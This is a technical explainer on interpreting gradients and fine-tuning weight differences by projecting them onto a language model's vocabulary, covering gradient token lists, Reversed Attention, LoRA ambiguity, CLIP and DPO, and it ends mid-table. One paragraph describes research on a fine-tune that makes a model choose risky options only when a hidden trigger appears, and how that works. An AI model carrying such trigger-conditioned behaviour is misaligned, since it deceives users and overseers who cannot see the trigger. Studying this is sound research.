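The algebra doesn't show whether the target token can still be read from the backward vector twenty layers below the output, or at earlier positions in the prompt. Katz and colleagues examined real gradients to find out. Their paper won a Best Paper Award at EMNLP 2024, a language processing conference.

The researchers used Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and several sizes of GPT-2. They drew 100 prompts at random from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs short factual prompts with false answers. For each prompt they ran one backward pass towards the false answer, using plain gradient descent without Adam or batching, so each gradient comes from one prompt and one target.

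The models originally answered about 84 per cent of the prompts wrongly, usually with just a word like *a* or *the*, so few of these edits replace a correct answer. Katz and colleagues found that this affected only one of their results, on how early the model's own answer appears in the MLP inputs.

The models date from 2019 to 2023. No one seems to have published a repeat of the token lists on newer models, though later papers have measured the rank and size of similar gradients in them.

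### From Barcelona to Paris

The most detailed example is *Lionel Messi plays for* in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 4,096 neurons in each MLP. The model answers *Barcelona*, and the training step moves it towards *Paris*. Because the prompt has six tokens, six token lists per matrix can replace a separate list for each of the 4,096 neurons. The lists come from the MLP's inputs for the first matrix and from the backward vectors for the second.

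At layer 14, Katz and colleagues obtained these lists, with the highest tokens for the inputs and the lowest for the backward vectors:

| Position | Input length | Highest tokens | Backward vector length | Lowest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | 9.50 | punctuation, *the* | 0.029 | *Paris, Paris, ienne* |
| *ion* | 7.81 | *fall, fish, wood* | 0.035 | *France, ée, É* |
| *el* | 7.73 | *Cruz, McC, Esp* | 0.067 | *Libyan, Libya, France* |
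| *Messi* | 6.94 | *Jr, Junior, Sr* | 0.165 | *vu, igmat, tain* |
| *plays* | 6.72 | *football, golf, alongside* | 0.026 | *Paris, hotels, Merit* |
| *for* | 6.60 | *Team, team, a* | 0.165 | *Paris, Paris, Copenhagen* |

(*Paris* can appear twice because GPT-2 has separate tokens for the word with and without a space before it.)

The row for *for* matches the theory well. Its backward vector is one of the two longest, and *Paris* is its lowest-ranked token, so the step adds *Paris* to the layer's output. *Copenhagen* is probably there because its token vector resembles that of *Paris*, another European capital.

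The row for *Messi*, the person the fact is about, is harder to interpret. Its backward vector is just as long, making it one of the two strongest at this layer, but its lowest tokens are word fragments with no obvious connection to Paris, France or football.

The input lists mostly show the model's predictions for the next token. It might predict *Jr* after *Messi* and *Team* after *plays for*. The step copies the input vectors into the first matrix, so the read side of the update doesn't simply list the words of the prompt. None of the top three tokens at *for* identifies Messi, but three tokens show very little of what a vector of 1,024 numbers contains.

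Katz and colleagues also projected all 4,096 neurons of each gradient to check that the short lists had not missed anything. In the second matrix, the neurons with the largest changes (lengths of 1.21, 0.35 and 0.30 in their sample) gain *Paris*. Neurons in the middle of the range, with lengths of about 0.03, lose it. These neurons fire negatively, as the derivation predicts. Their changes are all small because the output of GELU never falls below about −0.17, so such a neuron can receive at most 0.17 × 0.165, or 0.028, from the backward vector at *for*.

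In the first matrix, the largest changes are recognisable mixtures of the inputs. One neuron's top tokens are *Football, Jr, Team*. Another has *Jr, Junior, Sr* at the bottom of its list, which is the input at *Messi* with its sign reversed. Across both matrices, each neuron's tokens could be traced to only one or two of the six vectors.

### Pikachu, and an empty token in Llama 2

*Paris* is a convenient target because the lists also contain related words like *France*. When Katz and colleagues edited the smallest GPT-2 towards completing *Obama grew up in* with *Paris*, *Macron* appeared as well. As the derivation showed, such words can appear just because their token vectors are similar to that of *Paris*.

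A better example is the prompt *Pikachu is a type of*, edited towards *music* in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Music has nothing to do with Pikachu, so when the word appears in the gradient, it almost certainly comes from the training target. Katz and colleagues show results for every second layer. At the last position, *music* is the lowest-scoring token in all 18 layers shown from layer 12 upwards. In layers 0 to 6, the lowest-scoring tokens are fragments such as *tick* and *Benef*.

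At the other end of the same lists, the highest token in the top layers is *Pokémon*, the answer the step trains the model away from. In lower layers, it changes to *warrior*, *Avatar*, *mammals*, *Horses* and *dragons*. So the step adds *music* and also acts against a group of related words for creatures and characters.

The results for Llama2-7B were less clear. For the Messi prompt, *Paris* was second from the bottom at the last position, above a token that prints as an empty string. *Barcelona* was at the top in many layers, and some lists also included *Argentina*, the model's second guess. For *Eddy Cue is employed by*, where the edit changed the answer from *Apple* to *BBC*, *BBC* was only third from the bottom at the last position, again with an empty token below it, but it ranked last at some earlier positions.

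Katz and colleagues do not explain the empty token. Its vector may be unusually long, like the lengthened *Madrid* vector in the derivation. Someone who already knew the target could easily find it in these lists, but someone who didn't know it and read only the last entry would miss it.

### Vectors too short to read

Many of the backward vectors are close to zero, and their token lists can be misleading. In GPT-2 medium, even the zero vector has a list, with a comma, *the* and *and* at the top and *VIDIA*, *advertisement* and *Companies* at the bottom. The neurons with the smallest gradients, with lengths of about 0.001, had almost exactly the same list. *VIDIA* (from *NVIDIA*, the chip company) also appears in several places in the Messi results, although it has nothing to do with the edit.

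This is odd at first, because the logit lens normalises every vector before projecting it, which ought to make its length irrelevant. The reason is in the details of the normalisation:

$$\text{ln}_f(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v - \bar{v}}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(v) + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the average of the vector's entries, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\gamma$ is a learned scale and $\beta$ is a learned bias. The small constant $\epsilon$, which is 0.00001 in GPT-2, prevents division by zero. It is negligible for ordinary hidden vectors but not for gradients. At a width of 1,024, before the bias is added, a vector of length 0.165 has about 85 per cent of the length it would have without $\epsilon$, one of length 0.029 has 28 per cent, and one of length 0.001 has 1 per cent. The bias is added in full, so the token list for a very short vector is essentially the list for $\beta$.

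Katz and colleagues solve this with the normalised logit lens, which rescales the vector to length one before applying the ordinary lens. At that length, $\epsilon$ hardly matters. In the Pikachu example, at the position of *a*, *music* comes last in three of the 24 layers shown under the ordinary lens and in eleven under the normalised lens. At the position of *type*, *music* doesn't come last in any layer under either lens, so short length was not the only reason for unreadable lists.

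Rescaling also gives a vector that contributes almost nothing to the weights as clear a list as one that dominates the update. Katz and colleagues colour each cell by the vector's original length, and a list from the normalised lens needs that length shown beside it.

The artefact probably doesn't explain the empty token in Llama 2. That model's final normalisation has no bias, so a short vector weakens the scores without changing their order.

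### Measurements over a hundred edits

The examples could have been unusually readable, so Katz and colleagues also measured several quantities across all 100 prompts. The simplest was the rank of the gradient of the first MLP matrix. Outside the last layer, the rank equalled the number of prompt tokens more than 98.5 per cent of the time and was otherwise one or two lower. In the last layer it was always one, as the derivation predicts.

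The exact rank of a matrix depends on the cutoff below which singular values count as zero. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the same outer-product formula on Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B to detect questions that a model cannot answer. In one example, a matrix derived from the gradient had rank 269 with a cutoff of 0.0001 and rank 299 with a cutoff of 0.00001. *GRADE* instead used a measure that weights each direction by its strength. This weighting is also more useful than exact rank for reading an update. The Messi gradient, for example, has six directions, but most of its large entries come from one or two of them.

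The second measurement was the length of the backward vectors in GPT-2 XL, averaged over parts of the prompt. Most were close to zero, except at the subject's tokens in the early layers and at the last token of the prompt from about the second quarter of the layers. The paper's appendix places these peaks slightly later, at around the first quarter for the last subject token and the middle for the last prompt token. The length of the MLP's input did not predict the length of the backward vector. In the Messi example, the longest input is at *L*, which has one of the shortest backward vectors.

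Single edits show the same pattern. When the target for *Ipod Nano, developed by* was *BMW* instead of *Apple*, the strongest updates were at the token *Pod*. Katz and colleagues suggest that edits at the subject change the information that attention later carries from the subject to the end of the prompt. The length measurements are consistent with this, but do not test it.

This is also the result with the closest parallel on a newer model. In *Causal Path Alignment*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) averaged gradient lengths over 100 factual edits in GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5 7B. In both models, the average peaked at the last token of the subject and the last token of the relation, the part of the prompt that specifies the kind of fact, such as *is a citizen of*. However, they optimised a single hidden vector for an edit instead of taking a gradient step on all the weights, and did not project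 the gradients onto the vocabulary.

Katz and colleagues recorded the target token's rank in each backward vector's token list. At the last position, the target ranked among the lowest tokens in most layers of GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7B, though less so in the first few layers. At other positions in GPT-2 XL, it also generally ranked low, but less consistently.

In the later layers, the model's original answer tended to rank near the top of the list, but not at the very top. This follows from the coefficients in the first backward vector, because the step pushes hard towards one token and spreads the opposite push over every token to which the model gave appreciable probability.

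These results are not very surprising in the top layer, since the loss itself puts the target's vector into the backward vector. The measurements are more informative about the middle layers, where corrections from many blocks could have made the target unreadable. In these models the target mostly stayed readable there, at least at the last position.

### Why the early layers are hard to read

Katz and colleagues leave open whether gradients in the early layers use the same coordinates as the output. If they don't, unreadable token lists could result from the lens rather than the gradients. Later work on the logit lens makes this more plausible. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the lens is biased towards some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

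A newer method, the Jacobian lens, gives each layer its own token directions. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the method computes how a small change in the residual stream at a given layer changes the final residual stream, averages these derivatives over many prompts and positions, and multiplies the unembedding matrix by the average. If $J_\ell$ is the averaged matrix of derivatives for layer $\ell$, the direction for token $k$ is $u_k J_\ell$ instead of $u_k$. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

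The backward vector has the same form. Leaving out the final normalisation, the chain rule gives the backward vector at the last position of layer $\ell$ as

$$\delta_\ell = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=t]\big)\,u_k J_\ell$$

where $J_\ell$ now belongs to this particular prompt and position. So the backward vector is a combination of token directions at every layer, with the same coefficients as at the top. The logit lens finds the target only as far as $u_t J_\ell$ still resembles $u_t$. An averaged Jacobian might recover it in lower layers, if the prompt's own derivatives are close to the average.

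Training can also make the gradients at the input embeddings readable. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) describes small models trained on TinyStories with an additional loss, which trains the gradient at a token's input embedding, passed through the output matrix, to predict that same token. These gradients decode to the prompt instead of the target, and they are readable this way only in models trained for it.

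### The backward pass through attention

The experiments so far cover only the MLPs. Katz and Wolf, two of the same researchers, extended the analysis to attention. An attention block consists of several heads. In each head, every position produces a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j \le i$ and turns the results into shares $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. It then multiplies each value by its share and adds up the results.

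Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, showed that the backward pass computes a second table of the same triangular shape. Let $g_{ij}$ be how much the loss would rise if position $i$ took a little more of the value at position $j$. The entry in the new table is

$$R_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_m A_{im}\,g_{im}\Big)$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a query. They call this table the Reversed Attention. The backward vector for the query at $i$ is the sum of the keys weighted by $R_{ij}$, and the backward vector for the key at $j$ is the sum of the queries, weighted in the same way.

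Suppose the last position takes a share of 0.6 from *Italy* and 0.4 from *France*, and the target is *Paris*. Taking more from *Italy* would raise the loss at a rate of 0.1, and taking more from *France* would lower it at 0.2. The weighted average is −0.02. Ignoring the square root, the two entries are 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072 for *Italy* and 0.4 × (−0.18) = −0.072 for *France*. The update goes against the gradient, so it moves the query toward the key of *France* and away from the key of *Italy*. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite sign, but the derivation and most of the examples support the sign used here. The factor $A_{ij}$ also means that a position that currently receives almost no attention gets almost no update, however useful it might be.

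Katz and Wolf found this pattern in GPT-2 XL with the prompt *I like Italy and France. I visited the city of*. In one head of layer 30, the step towards *Paris* strengthened the link from the last word to *France* and weakened the link to *Italy*. A step towards *Rome* did the reverse. In the smallest GPT-2, with the prompt *Cherry tomato is a type of*, one head's ordinary attention went mostly to the first token, as is common in heads that have little effect. The head's Reversed Attention linked the last word to *tomato* when the target was *tomato*, and to *Cherry* when the target was *cherry*.

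The Reversed Attention table refers to positions in the prompt and is not a vocabulary projection. It therefore doesn't depend on whether a layer shares the output's coordinates, but it cannot show a token that is absent from the prompt. For the *Paris* edit, it indicates which positions in the prompt the model should attend to for the answer, while the answer itself appears in the MLP lists.

Katz and Wolf also tested whether the table identifies heads that matter. They switched off all the heads, turned them back on in order of the size of their Reversed Attention, and measured how quickly accuracy recovered. They compared this with causal mediation, which measures each head's effect by intervening on it separately. In GPT-2 XL, with five worked examples in each prompt, the areas under the recovery curve for naming a country's capital were 0.42 for Reversed Attention, 0.40 for causal mediation,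 0.19 for a random order and 0.07 for ordering by ordinary attention. Causal mediation did better when the prompt contained few or no examples and the model struggled with the task. On finding antonyms with one example, causal mediation scored 0.15 and Reversed Attention 0.07. Reversed Attention takes much less compute, since it needs one forward and one backward pass per prompt instead of a separate run for every head.

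In another test, Katz and Wolf averaged the Reversed Attention over training prompts and added a scaled version of it to the model's ordinary attention, without changing any weights. GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 0 to 94 per cent on capitalising a word with no examples in the prompt, and from 18 to 56 per cent on antonyms with one example. Adding averaged ordinary attention instead gave 0 and 43 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a readable table because the intervention changes what the model does. But all the prompts had to have the same length and format, and they present the method as a proof of concept, which full gradient descent outperforms.

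### Where the update goes and where a fact is kept

These experiments suggest what a single gradient step does as a model begins to memorise a fact. In the middle and upper layers, the step adds the target's token vector to the MLP's output, mainly in response to the input at the end of the prompt. It also subtracts the vectors of tokens the model had considered likely. In lower layers, it makes large changes in response to the subject, but these changes are mostly unreadable as tokens. In some attention heads, it strengthens the links to words in the prompt that are related to the target.

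The length of a backward vector measures how sensitive the loss is to a layer's output at one position. It does not measure where the model stores the old fact, or what the model will rely on once it has learned the new one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, gradients were large at both the subject and the relation before the edit. After the edit, the researchers corrupted the prompt and restored individual MLP outputs to see which ones recovered the new answer. The subject's contribution had grown enormously, and the relation's much less. Some imbalance was to be expected, because their editing method inserts its change at the subject, but large gradients at both positions did not lead to equal reliance on both.

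Another limitation is that the gradient comes from a single prompt, so it contains one target and the model's own guesses. Im and colleagues showed that in their simplified transformer, the same kind of term, averaged over a whole dataset, becomes statistics about which tokens occur together. A fact that appears in many wordings would have to remain detectable after that averaging and after the updates from every unrelated text.

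Even several steps on the same text can make the right tokens more likely without storing a usable fact. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) took a few gradient steps on a late-layer MLP output matrix while a model read a long document. The model became better at predicting the rest of the document, but not at retrieving particular facts from it. The paper attributes this to a general shift towards the document's names, vocabulary and style. Retrieval would need a link from a particular cue to a particular answer, which those few steps did not form.

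## Inspection: weight differences of fine-tuned models read as tokens

A downloaded fine-tuned model usually comes without the prompts and targets used to train it, which Katz and colleagues had for their gradients. To read its weight difference $\Delta W$ as tokens, one chooses vectors of length $d$ from it, projects them onto the vocabulary and looks at the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. But Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call such differences "not generally interpretable" and instead train models to describe their own changes in words.

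### From two sets of weights to a token list

Subtracting the base weights reveals changes too small to notice in the fine-tuned weights alone. For example, in the three-token model with the vectors (2, 0) for *Paris*, (1, 1) for *Rome* and (−1, 1) for *tea*, fine-tuning might move one neuron's value from (0.50, 0.20) to (0.48, 0.25).

| Token | Score of base value | Score of fine-tuned value | Score of difference |
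|---|---|---|---|
| *Paris* | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| *Rome* | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| *tea* | −0.30 | −0.23 | 0.07 |

The neuron promotes *Paris* most and *tea* least both before and after training. Only the difference shows that training moved it towards *tea*.

The next choice is which vectors to project. In an MLP, one can project each neuron's change separately, using the columns of the change to $W_{\text{in}}$ and the rows of the change to $W_{\text{out}}$. The smallest GPT-2 has 73,728 such vectors, so a reader has to sample them or start with the longest. The singular vectors of $\Delta W$ are easier to manage because each matrix has at most 768 pairs, sorted by strength. Each pair captures a change that many neurons share, but its sign is arbitrary and it may blend several things the model learned.

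### Why LoRA's columns should not be read one by one

A LoRA of rank eight consists of eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$, and it is tempting to project each of them as if it were one thing the model had learned. But for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$,

$$\Delta W = BA = (BG)(G^{-1}A)$$

*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) uses this identity to choose a way of comparing LoRAs that $G$ doesn't affect. The model depends only on the product of the two LoRA matrices, but the columns of $BG$ can have quite different token lists from the columns of $B$.

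Suppose a rank-two LoRA responds to *film* by writing *wonderful*, and to *court* by writing *guilty*. Call the read-side rows $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the write-side columns $b_1$ and $b_2$. For any number $c$,

$$b_1 a_1 + b_2 a_2 = (b_1 + c\,b_2)\,a_1 + b_2\,(a_2 - c\,a_1)$$

With $c = 1$, the first column on the right promotes both *wonderful* and *guilty*, and the second row has *court* at one end of its list and *film* at the other. This is the same matrix written differently, but a reader might conclude that the model had learned to contrast courts with films.

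The apparent importance of a column is just as arbitrary. Deleting the second pair on the right removes $b_2(a_2 - c\,a_1)$, which we can make as large as we like by choosing a large $c$. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that, under its conditions, deleting one labelled pair can change the product by any amount from its smallest nonzero singular value upwards, depending only on the choice of $G$. A rank-one LoRA avoids the problem because $G$ is then a single number, which can change only the length and sign of the two vectors.

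The usual solution is to read the singular vectors of the product. *W2T* (2026) proves that the singular value decomposition is the same for every choice of $G$, and computes it from the two thin factors. Two people who analyse the same LoRA this way will get the same token lists, apart from signs and ties between equally strong directions.

Attention has the same ambiguity. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that a head depends on its query and key matrices only through their product, and likewise for its value and output matrices. One can therefore mix the columns of the query matrix and compensate in the key matrix without changing what the model computes. MLP neurons can't be mixed this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

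### Film reviews in GPT-2

Dar and colleagues seem to have been the first in this literature to read a fine-tuning difference as tokens. At the output of the smallest GPT-2, they replaced the unembedding matrix with a classification head, a small matrix with one vector per label. They then trained the top three of the model's twelve layers to label film reviews as positive or negative.

In each of the three layers, they sampled four difference vectors from each of six groups of weights: the attention queries, keys, values and outputs, and the first and second MLP matrices. They judged by hand how many of these vectors had token lists that fitted the task.

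One vector from the first MLP matrix in layer 9 had *amazing, movies, wonderful, love* at one end, with *masterpiece* further down. Another had *incompetence, useless, pointless* at one end and *versatile, richness, inspiring* at the other. All 12 vectors from the first MLP matrices fitted, as did most of those from the attention queries, keys and values. No vector fitted among the 12 from the second MLP matrices or the 12 from the attention outputs, the two groups that write to the residual stream.

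The judges knew the task, and their standard was loose. They counted, for example, an attention key vector with *Then, Instead, Unfortunately, Why* at one end and *any, currently, active* at the other. Geva and colleagues had shown that people also find themes in the token lists of random vectors. But generous judging alone doesn't explain why the same people found something in every vector from the first MLP matrices and nothing in 24 write-side vectors.

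Several of the readable lists contrasted film fans' language with office language, such as *movie, really, funny* against *Regulation, Quarterly*, and weren't about sentiment. A reader who didn't know the task could probably have guessed from these lists that it involved film reviews, but might not have guessed that the model had learned to separate good reviews from bad ones.

A second experiment gives some functional evidence that these layers use token-like information. Dar and colleagues took hidden vectors from GPT-2 medium, converted them to token scores and then into the smaller model's coordinates, and fed them to the three fine-tuned layers without any further training to connect the two models. Three of 11 attempts with different random seeds reached about 70 per cent accuracy on film reviews, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The other eight did not clearly beat chance.

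### Why the write side may have stayed unreadable

Dar and colleagues call the split between the two sides curious. The algebra of a gradient step suggests an explanation, but this is an inference they did not test.

Write $w_+$ and $w_-$ for the head's vectors for the two labels, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the model's probabilities. By the same derivation as for a token loss, the first backward vector is

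$$\delta_h = -p_-\,(w_+ - w_-) \quad \text{or} \quad \delta_h = p_+\,(w_+ - w_-)$$

for a positive or a negative review. The unembedding vectors have dropped out. If we ignore the final normalisation and Adam's rescaling, every step moves the last layer's MLP values along $w_+ - w_-$. A new classification head normally starts with random numbers, so at first this direction has no reason to resemble any token.

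The read side still receives copies of the layer's inputs, scaled by each neuron's error. The backward vector has opposite signs for positive and negative reviews, so the error generally does too. Over many reviews, each key accumulates roughly the average input from positive reviews minus the average from negative ones, or the reverse. Inputs in the upper layers can be read as tokens, so the token list for this difference should have praise at one end and complaints at the other.

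If this account is right, the change in the classification head should resemble the changes in the keys, because the head also receives copies of the vectors it reads. The lists support this. The head's vector for negative reviews moved towards *lame, incompetent, bland, mediocre*, and its vector for positive reviews towards *passions, pioneers, cherish, friendships*. The fragments *knit* and *accompan* also appear in both the positive vector's list and several of the read-side lists.

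The repetition may also explain why single attention columns were readable even though their basis is arbitrary. If a change to the query matrix lies mostly along one direction, every column contains some multiple of that direction, so mixing the columns leaves the same words in the lists.

But the readable head is also a problem for the explanation, because the backward vector is made from the head's vectors. Once those had moved towards sentiment words, the write side should have started to move towards them too. The explanation holds only if, for most of training, the head's random starting values outweighed what it learned. It also doesn't account for the lists about films and offices, because the topic common to all the reviews should mostly cancel between the two labels.

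One could test this directly by training the same layers to predict the word *positive* or *negative* through the unembedding matrix. If the classification head makes the write side unreadable, the write side should become readable after this training.

### A LoRA that adds one direction

In a language model trained to predict tokens, the write side of a fine-tune can be readable, at least for some tasks. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied fine-tunes that affect a model well beyond its training examples. In one task, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, learned always to choose the safer of two options or, in other runs, the riskier one. The training data did not label the options as safe or risky, but the model trained on safer choices could then identify itself as cautious.

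A rank-64 LoRA on the second MLP matrix of a single layer worked as well as LoRAs on the MLPs of every layer, with the best results around layer 22. The researchers recorded the vector that the single-layer LoRA added at each of the last 20 tokens of two texts, a training example and a description of the battle of Trafalgar. Across all pairs of these 40 vectors, the cosine similarity was almost always close to 1 or −1, so the LoRA added nearly the same direction in both texts, sometimes with the sign flipped. In effect, it had become a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour.

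This leaves one vector to read instead of dozens. For the safe model at layer 22, the top ten tokens were *cautious*, *cautions*, six words for lowering or having less of something (in English, Chinese, Japanese, Kannada and Russian), a Hindi conjunction and *clarinet*. The training data didn't label the safe options, so these words probably reflect a concept the model already had.

The list is less conclusive to a reader who doesn't know the task. More of the words refer to reduction than to caution, and all ten scores lie between 0.07 and 0.08, so the order means very little. Across layers 20 to 29, however, the researchers tended to judge a larger share of tokens relevant at layers where a LoRA worked better, which makes it less likely that they were finding themes in noise.

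The vectors did not look interpretable for the other tasks, in which the model learned to identify a city from its distances to other cities, or a function such as $3x + 2$ from its inputs and outputs. Single-layer LoRAs did teach the model functions, so a meaningless token list does not show that training had no effect. When the researchers trained steering vectors directly for the same function, different random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity. Different vectors can evidently produce the same behaviour, and they needn't all point towards the words that describe it.

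A token list also doesn't show *when* a vector will matter, because a vocabulary projection leaves out the vector's indirect effects. In another task, the model learned to choose risky options only if the prompt contained a trigger. A vector added at the same position, whether or not the trigger was present, reproduced this conditional behaviour on new examples of the training task. When Wang and colleagues restored the last token's original attention queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working. They suggest that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger, which then pushes the model towards the risky option.

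Wang and colleagues found their vectors by running text through the LoRA, so their result depends on that text as well as on $\Delta W$. The strongest singular vector of $\Delta W$ would give the same direction only if the MLP's activations regularly had a large component along the matching input direction, because a matrix can act strongly on an input that never occurs.

### Flowers, pets and birds in CLIP

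The clearest readings of singular vectors come from an image model. CLIP places images and texts in a common space, so a photograph of a poppy lies close to the phrase "a poppy". In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on three datasets (flowers, pets and birds). For attention heads in the last four layers, they multiplied the value and output matrices, then took the difference between the products before and after fine-tuning. Multiplying first avoids ambiguity, because different pairs of matrices can give the same product. They then computed the singular vectors of the difference.

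They compared these vectors with the CLIP encodings of phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, instead of projecting them onto tokens. The strongest vectors from the flower model matched phrases such as "alpine flowers" and "oriental photinia". Those from the pet model matched "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau", and those from the bird model matched "black catbird" and "chiffchaff". A language model classified most of the singular vectors as fitting the training domain, after both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

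The fine-tuned weights had almost the same singular vectors as the original weights, so here too the information was in the difference between them. The share of relevant vectors is harder to interpret without a comparison, since an image model presumably has many directions for plants and animals before fine-tuning. The language model was also given the domain and only had to label whether an explanation fitted it.

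The study also tested how to turn a vector into words. Taking the nearest phrases, as a vocabulary projection does with tokens, gave coherent lists that captured only a narrow part of the vector. Longer lists hardly helped. For example, a direction for "a red apple" might produce a list of apples and leave out the colour. Gentile and colleagues therefore built up each vector as a weighted sum of phrases. They chose each new phrase partly to explain what the earlier phrases had missed and partly for how well it fitted with them. The resulting explanations were nearly as coherent and reconstructed the vector much better. A coherent token list may likewise cover only part of what a direction in a language model does.

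The readable vectors here were on the write side, unlike those in Dar and colleagues' film-review classifier. If the training compared images with the encodings of their class names, as is common with CLIP, the loss would have pushed the outputs directly towards text vectors. That would fit the explanation based on the classification head, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether that explanation is correct.

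### Toxic neurons and preference training

A model's behaviour can change a lot while its write-side vectors hardly move. In 2024, Lee and colleagues studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO) made GPT-2 medium less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) report in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that Lee and colleagues attributed the effect mainly to a few toxic neurons firing less. These neurons still promoted toxic words, but changes in earlier layers made them fire less strongly.

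Yang and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and the newer Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In all four models, the MLP value vectors after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those before it. Projecting the fine-tuned vectors would therefore give almost the same token lists as projecting the original ones. DPO mostly changed how strongly the neurons fired, which such a projection does not show.

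The difference between two vectors can be readable even when their cosine similarity is 0.99. If the vectors have equal length, the difference is about 14 per cent of that length. In the three-token example, the neuron that moved towards *tea* had a similarity of 0.995.

The researchers also tested whether token lists could identify the neurons responsible for the change. They projected every value vector onto the vocabulary and labelled a neuron toxic if a language model classified any of its ten nearest tokens as toxic. Then, in the original model, they set only these neurons' activations to their post-DPO averages. This achieved 20 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, where 59 neurons qualified, but no more than 2 per cent in any of the other models. Choosing instead the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched a separately trained toxicity direction achieved between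 2.5 and 24 per cent, depending on the model.

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, a little over half of all neurons pushed less towards toxicity and the others pushed more, leaving each layer slightly less toxic on balance. When Yang and colleagues set every neuron in the first group to its post-DPO activation, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 medium and Mistral, and 85 to 94 per cent as far in Llama and Gemma. Many of these neurons have no obvious connection to toxic words. Picking out a handful of neurons by their token lists would have given a plausible explanation for the change but missed most of it, especially in the newer models.

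### When the unembedding matrix changes too

All these readings treat the unembedding matrix as a fixed dictionary. Some fine-tunes also change this matrix, and it can account for most of the update. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, trained LoRAs on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to improve its scores as a tutor. Their LoRAs covered the unembedding matrix and all the attention and MLP matrices. Depending on the LoRA rank, 75 to 93 per cent of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries) was in the unembedding matrix. Even per entry, the unembedding matrix changed 18 to 30 times more than any of the 64 layers.

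The training targets repeated the same teaching choices within each lesson plan and took their descriptions from a fixed bank of 100 phrases. The model learned to do the same, and in a test on 30 cases, 748 of its 750 descriptions came word for word from the bank. The researchers conclude that the fine-tune mainly changed how the model turns its last hidden vector into words, and left the earlier computation mostly as it was. They trained each LoRA once and measured the size of the changes, not their separate effects on behaviour, so the energy figures don't prove this. But when they used more varied targets, the share in the unembedding matrix fell to between 41 and 80 per cent, as expected under their interpretation.

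Let $h$ and $h'$ be the last hidden vector before and after fine-tuning. The change in the token scores is

$$h'(W_U + \Delta W_U) - h\,W_U = (h' - h)\,W_U + h'\,\Delta W_U$$

Projecting the layer changes can explain only the first term on the right. The second term comes from the unembedding matrix and needs to be read separately.

$\Delta W_U$ is easier to read than an MLP matrix because it already has one column per token. Each singular vector on the output side is therefore a list of token scores and needs no projection. The matching vector on the input side has length $d$ and shows which hidden vectors trigger those tokens.

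In the tutoring experiment, the LoRA trained on repetitive targets shared about half of its output directions in the unembedding matrix with the LoRAs trained on varied targets, but only 3 per cent of its input directions. The researchers attribute the overlap in output directions to the option tokens that both kinds of training promoted. Lists of promoted tokens might therefore look similar for a tutor that repeats itself and one that doesn't, even though the two respond to different hidden vectors.

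A large change to the unembedding matrix also affects how the other matrices read. Suppose the change to the unembedding matrix has rank one, $\Delta W_U = a^{\top}t$, where $t$ contains one number per token. Projecting any vector $b$ with the new matrix gives

$$b\,(W_U + \Delta W_U) = b\,W_U + (b \cdot a)\,t$$

The new matrix adds the same token pattern $t$ to every list, in proportion to $b \cdot a$. If this pattern is strong, the trained phrases could appear in the lists for layers that learned nothing about them, and even in lists for vectors from the base model. The base matrix is therefore safer for finding which layers changed and how. The new matrix is better for estimating what a vector contributes to the fine-tuned model's output.

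## Control tests: how far the token lists can be trusted

Dar and colleagues judged their fine-tuning lists by eye. Researchers have since tested several ways a readable list can mislead. Most of these tests use ordinary weights or single gradients, so they show more about what could go wrong with fine-tuning lists than about how often it does.

### Real weights against shuffled weights

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, used a score instead of human judges. They looked up a vector's top tokens in a separate set of word embeddings and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. A list of countries scores higher than a jumble, though even a jumble scores above zero because the average includes each token paired with itself. As a control, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps the numbers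 but destroys their arrangement.

They compared the logit lens with their own tuned lens, which adds a learned translation for each layer $\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x) = \text{LL}(x A_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that hidden vectors from layer $\ell$ give scores as close as possible to the model's final ones. For hidden vectors, this clearly helps, and it removes much of the logit lens's bias towards some tokens. For the weights of Pythia 125M, a small open model, the average scores were:

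| Vectors | Logit lens, real | Logit lens, shuffled | Tuned lens, real | Tuned lens, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
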